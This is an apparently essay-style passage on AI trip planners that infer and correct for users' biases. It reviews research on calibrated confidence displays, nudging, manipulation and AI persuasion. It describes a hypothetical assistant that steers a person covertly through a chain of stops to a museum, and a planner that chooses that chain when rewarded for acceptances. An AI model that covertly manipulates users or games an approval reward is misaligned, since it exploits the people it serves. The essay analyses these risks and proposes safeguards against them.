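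Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead people, and they do not recommend it for practical use. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration, but a regular user might notice it. If the display shows 90 per cent for advice that is right 70 per cent of the time, a user expects about 18 of 20 recommendations to be right and sees about 14. With an accurate display, a result that poor would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. A user who notices this has good reason to distrust the display even when it is accurate.

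*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proposes a way to adapt the display to the person while keeping it accurate. Suppose the assistant gives a 70 per cent chance of crowds at the museum on each of 100 days, and the museum is crowded on 70 of them. The person expected crowds on 50 of the 100 days, but only 25 of those were crowded. They expected a quiet visit on the other 50, and 45 of those were crowded. The assistant's figure is right on average, but it misleads the person when they combine it with their own expectation. They will be surest of crowds when they and the assistant both expect them, even though crowds are less likely on those days.

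The assistant can solve this by making its stated confidence accurate separately for each level of the person's own confidence. It would show 50 per cent on days when the person expects crowds and 90 per cent on other days. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that, in some cases, people who give more weight to higher confidence cannot make the best decisions using figures that are accurate only on average. The best decisions are always possible if the figures are fully aligned with the person's own confidence in this way.

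They also examined 15,063 earlier predictions by 471 people on the four kinds of question Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. But the tasks differed in other ways, so the researchers called for an experiment.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In the clearest comparison, two groups saw cards selected in the same way, but one group saw the original confidence values and the other saw realigned values. Realigning the values raised the rate of best guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for this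 effect was strong for people whose first guess was already the best one, but weak for those whose first guess was not.

An aligned display can therefore help without misleading anyone, although the measured benefit is small. The display also requires an estimate of how confident the person was before the advice, so a trip planner would have to ask or guess.

### Whether the person's own judgement can settle the matter

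A *nudge* is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". This standard resembles De Peuter and Kaski's, since both measure success by what the person wants.

The best argument for nudging is that an adviser cannot avoid influencing people. The trip planner has to recommend something first, so it may as well choose an order that helps. Nudges also leave people free to refuse, and *Misconceptions about nudges* points out that many of them, such as calorie labels, give people information. In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (2017), Sunstein distinguishes among people who already have clear preferences, people who struggle with self-control, and people who would be content with several outcomes. Our art lover has a clear preference, and a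 defender of nudging could say the chain just helps them satisfy it.

The standard is harder to apply when the advice itself shapes what the person prefers. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is content with whichever health plan she gets by default. A day-tripper might likewise enjoy the museum if the chain led there, and a compact day just as much if it didn't. The assistant could not use their satisfaction afterwards to decide which to recommend. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises Sugden's version of this objection, which is that if people's preferences depend on the context, those preferences can't determine which context to give them.

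Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the idea of correcting for biases to find what a person really wants. They argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. De Peuter and Kaski's model has much the same structure. The reward parameters ω belong to the inner agent, the bias parameters θ describe the shell, and the assistant tries to serve the inner agent.

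The objection is strongest when a person has never thought about the question. Our day-tripper has never compared the distant museum with the places they usually visit, so they may have no settled view for the assistant to discover. They may form one only when somebody describes the museum, and a different description might lead to a different view. A precise estimate of ω would then measure something that did not exist until the assistant asked.

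*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a reply based on what it calls structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's preferences are consistent with each other, not how the person reasons. An adviser can correct conflicting preferences without assuming that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside the person. For example, if the day-tripper says they would gladly walk a kilometre for great art but never considers a museum 600 metres away, the assistant can point out the mismatch.

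An assistant can avoid relying on either theory by telling the person what it has noticed and letting them decide. If they then choose the museum, the assistant can claim to have helped them without assuming they have a hidden rational self. If they still prefer to stay nearby, the assistant should treat that as their preference. This doesn't fully answer Sugden, because the wording of the explanation is also a context that can shape the choice. But the person can at least see that influence and challenge it.

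### What makes influence manipulative

A hidden chain could be manipulative even if the person enjoys the museum. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features used to define manipulation.

| Feature | Meaning | In the hidden chain |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person would increase the system's reward | Present, because the planner scores better when the person accepts the museum |
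| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects an objective | Present if the planner chose the chapel because it leads to the museum |
| Covertness | The person does not know how the system is trying to influence them | Present, because the person does not know what the chapel is for |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | Absent for the art lover, present for the person with a bad knee |

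This approach lets a designer examine each feature separately instead of arguing about a single word. It also applies to systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone. A system can have intent in this sense without being conscious. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

However, each feature is difficult to use in a definition. Incentives are too common, because any adviser that aims to improve people's decisions has an incentive to influence them. Researchers disagree on how to measure intent. Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise and on whose values are used to compare the outcomes. Some researchers avoid this last problem by calling all intentional influence manipulative, but Carroll and colleagues reply that a program that chooses maths exercises to help a student learn would then count as manipulative.

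Covertness is the main difference between the hidden chain and an open one. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. It is still unclear how much the person must know. The day-tripper needs to know that the assistant is leading them towards a museum they would otherwise ignore, but they don't need to understand tree search.

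Designers can also make manipulation less rewarding. Carroll and colleagues describe one method, in which a system plans as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of the person's state. The trip planner, for example, could recommend a stop without explanation only if the stop would be worth adding even without a museum visit afterward. On a full day, the chapel would fail this test because those 15 minutes could be better spent. The assistant could still recommend the chain if it told the person where it led.

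De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a highly accurate model of a person could weaken that person's control by exploiting their biases. The same planner could lead the day-tripper to an expensive gift shop if its designer replaced the person's reward function with the shop's profits. They also argue that an assistant that gives advice has to be understandable, because it must convince the person. The chain is a counterexample, since the assistant convinces the person one stop at a time without ever giving the real reason.

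Legal rules face similar problems of definition. The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act concerned techniques used "purposefully" when *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) examined it. Under the paper's interpretation, an AI system's behaviour meets this condition only if it shows a systematic pattern and doesn't happen by chance, but the system doesn't have to reason like a human. A chain that a planner chose for its effect would fit that description better than a lucky sequence of recommendations. The paper predates the final law, however, so a designer can't use it to decide whether a particular chain is legal.

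Carroll and colleagues note that the law requires intent for market manipulation in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They also describe how enforcement is difficult when a company generates so many personalised messages that it can't later recover what each customer saw. A trip planner that adapts to each person's habits should therefore record every recommendation and the inference behind it.

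### When an explanation is too persuasive

Explaining the museum openly is better than hiding the purpose of the chain, but even an open explanation can overwhelm a person's judgement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The AI shifted their views by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

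The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at detecting false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

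The AI also affected how much real money people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. But this fading does little to protect a day-tripper, whose decision takes effect the same afternoon.

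The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, mostly by providing information, and the results show that an assistant can put considerable pressure on somebody just by explaining at length. They leave open how much more it could achieve by exploiting a known bias. To avoid that pressure, the trip planner should give only the distance, the walking time and one or two reasons the person can check.

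### Working rules

An assistant should tell the person about a bias it has inferred once that bias starts to change its advice. It can do this without using the word "bias", for example by saying, "You seem to skip places more than 500 metres away. Should I keep suggesting only nearby ones?" The person then knows what the assistant has assumed and how their answer will affect its suggestions, and the assistant avoids treating its inference as a fact.

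The person should be able to correct the assistant's assumption and see the advice change. If they say they dislike long walks, the assistant should stop trying to get around that limit and should not override their answer after a few more refusals. Some people will give that answer out of habit and miss a museum they would have loved. The assistant can leave the museum on the list and mention it again if something relevant changes, such as a new tram stop opening outside.

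Designers should not reward acceptance itself. If a designer adds a bonus of 0.05 to the assistant's score for every recommendation the person accepts, the hidden chain scores 0.062 for the trip and 0.15 for three acceptances, a total of 0.212. Recommending the museum directly to someone who would accept it scores only 0.133. The assistant would therefore choose the chain even for a person without the habit, who doesn't need it. Any bonus above about 0.01 has this effect.

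Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models trained to win human approval, which may learn to sound authoritative when they are wrong. They suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The trip planner could ask at the end of the day whether the person would have wanted the museum suggestion if they had known from the start how far they would walk.
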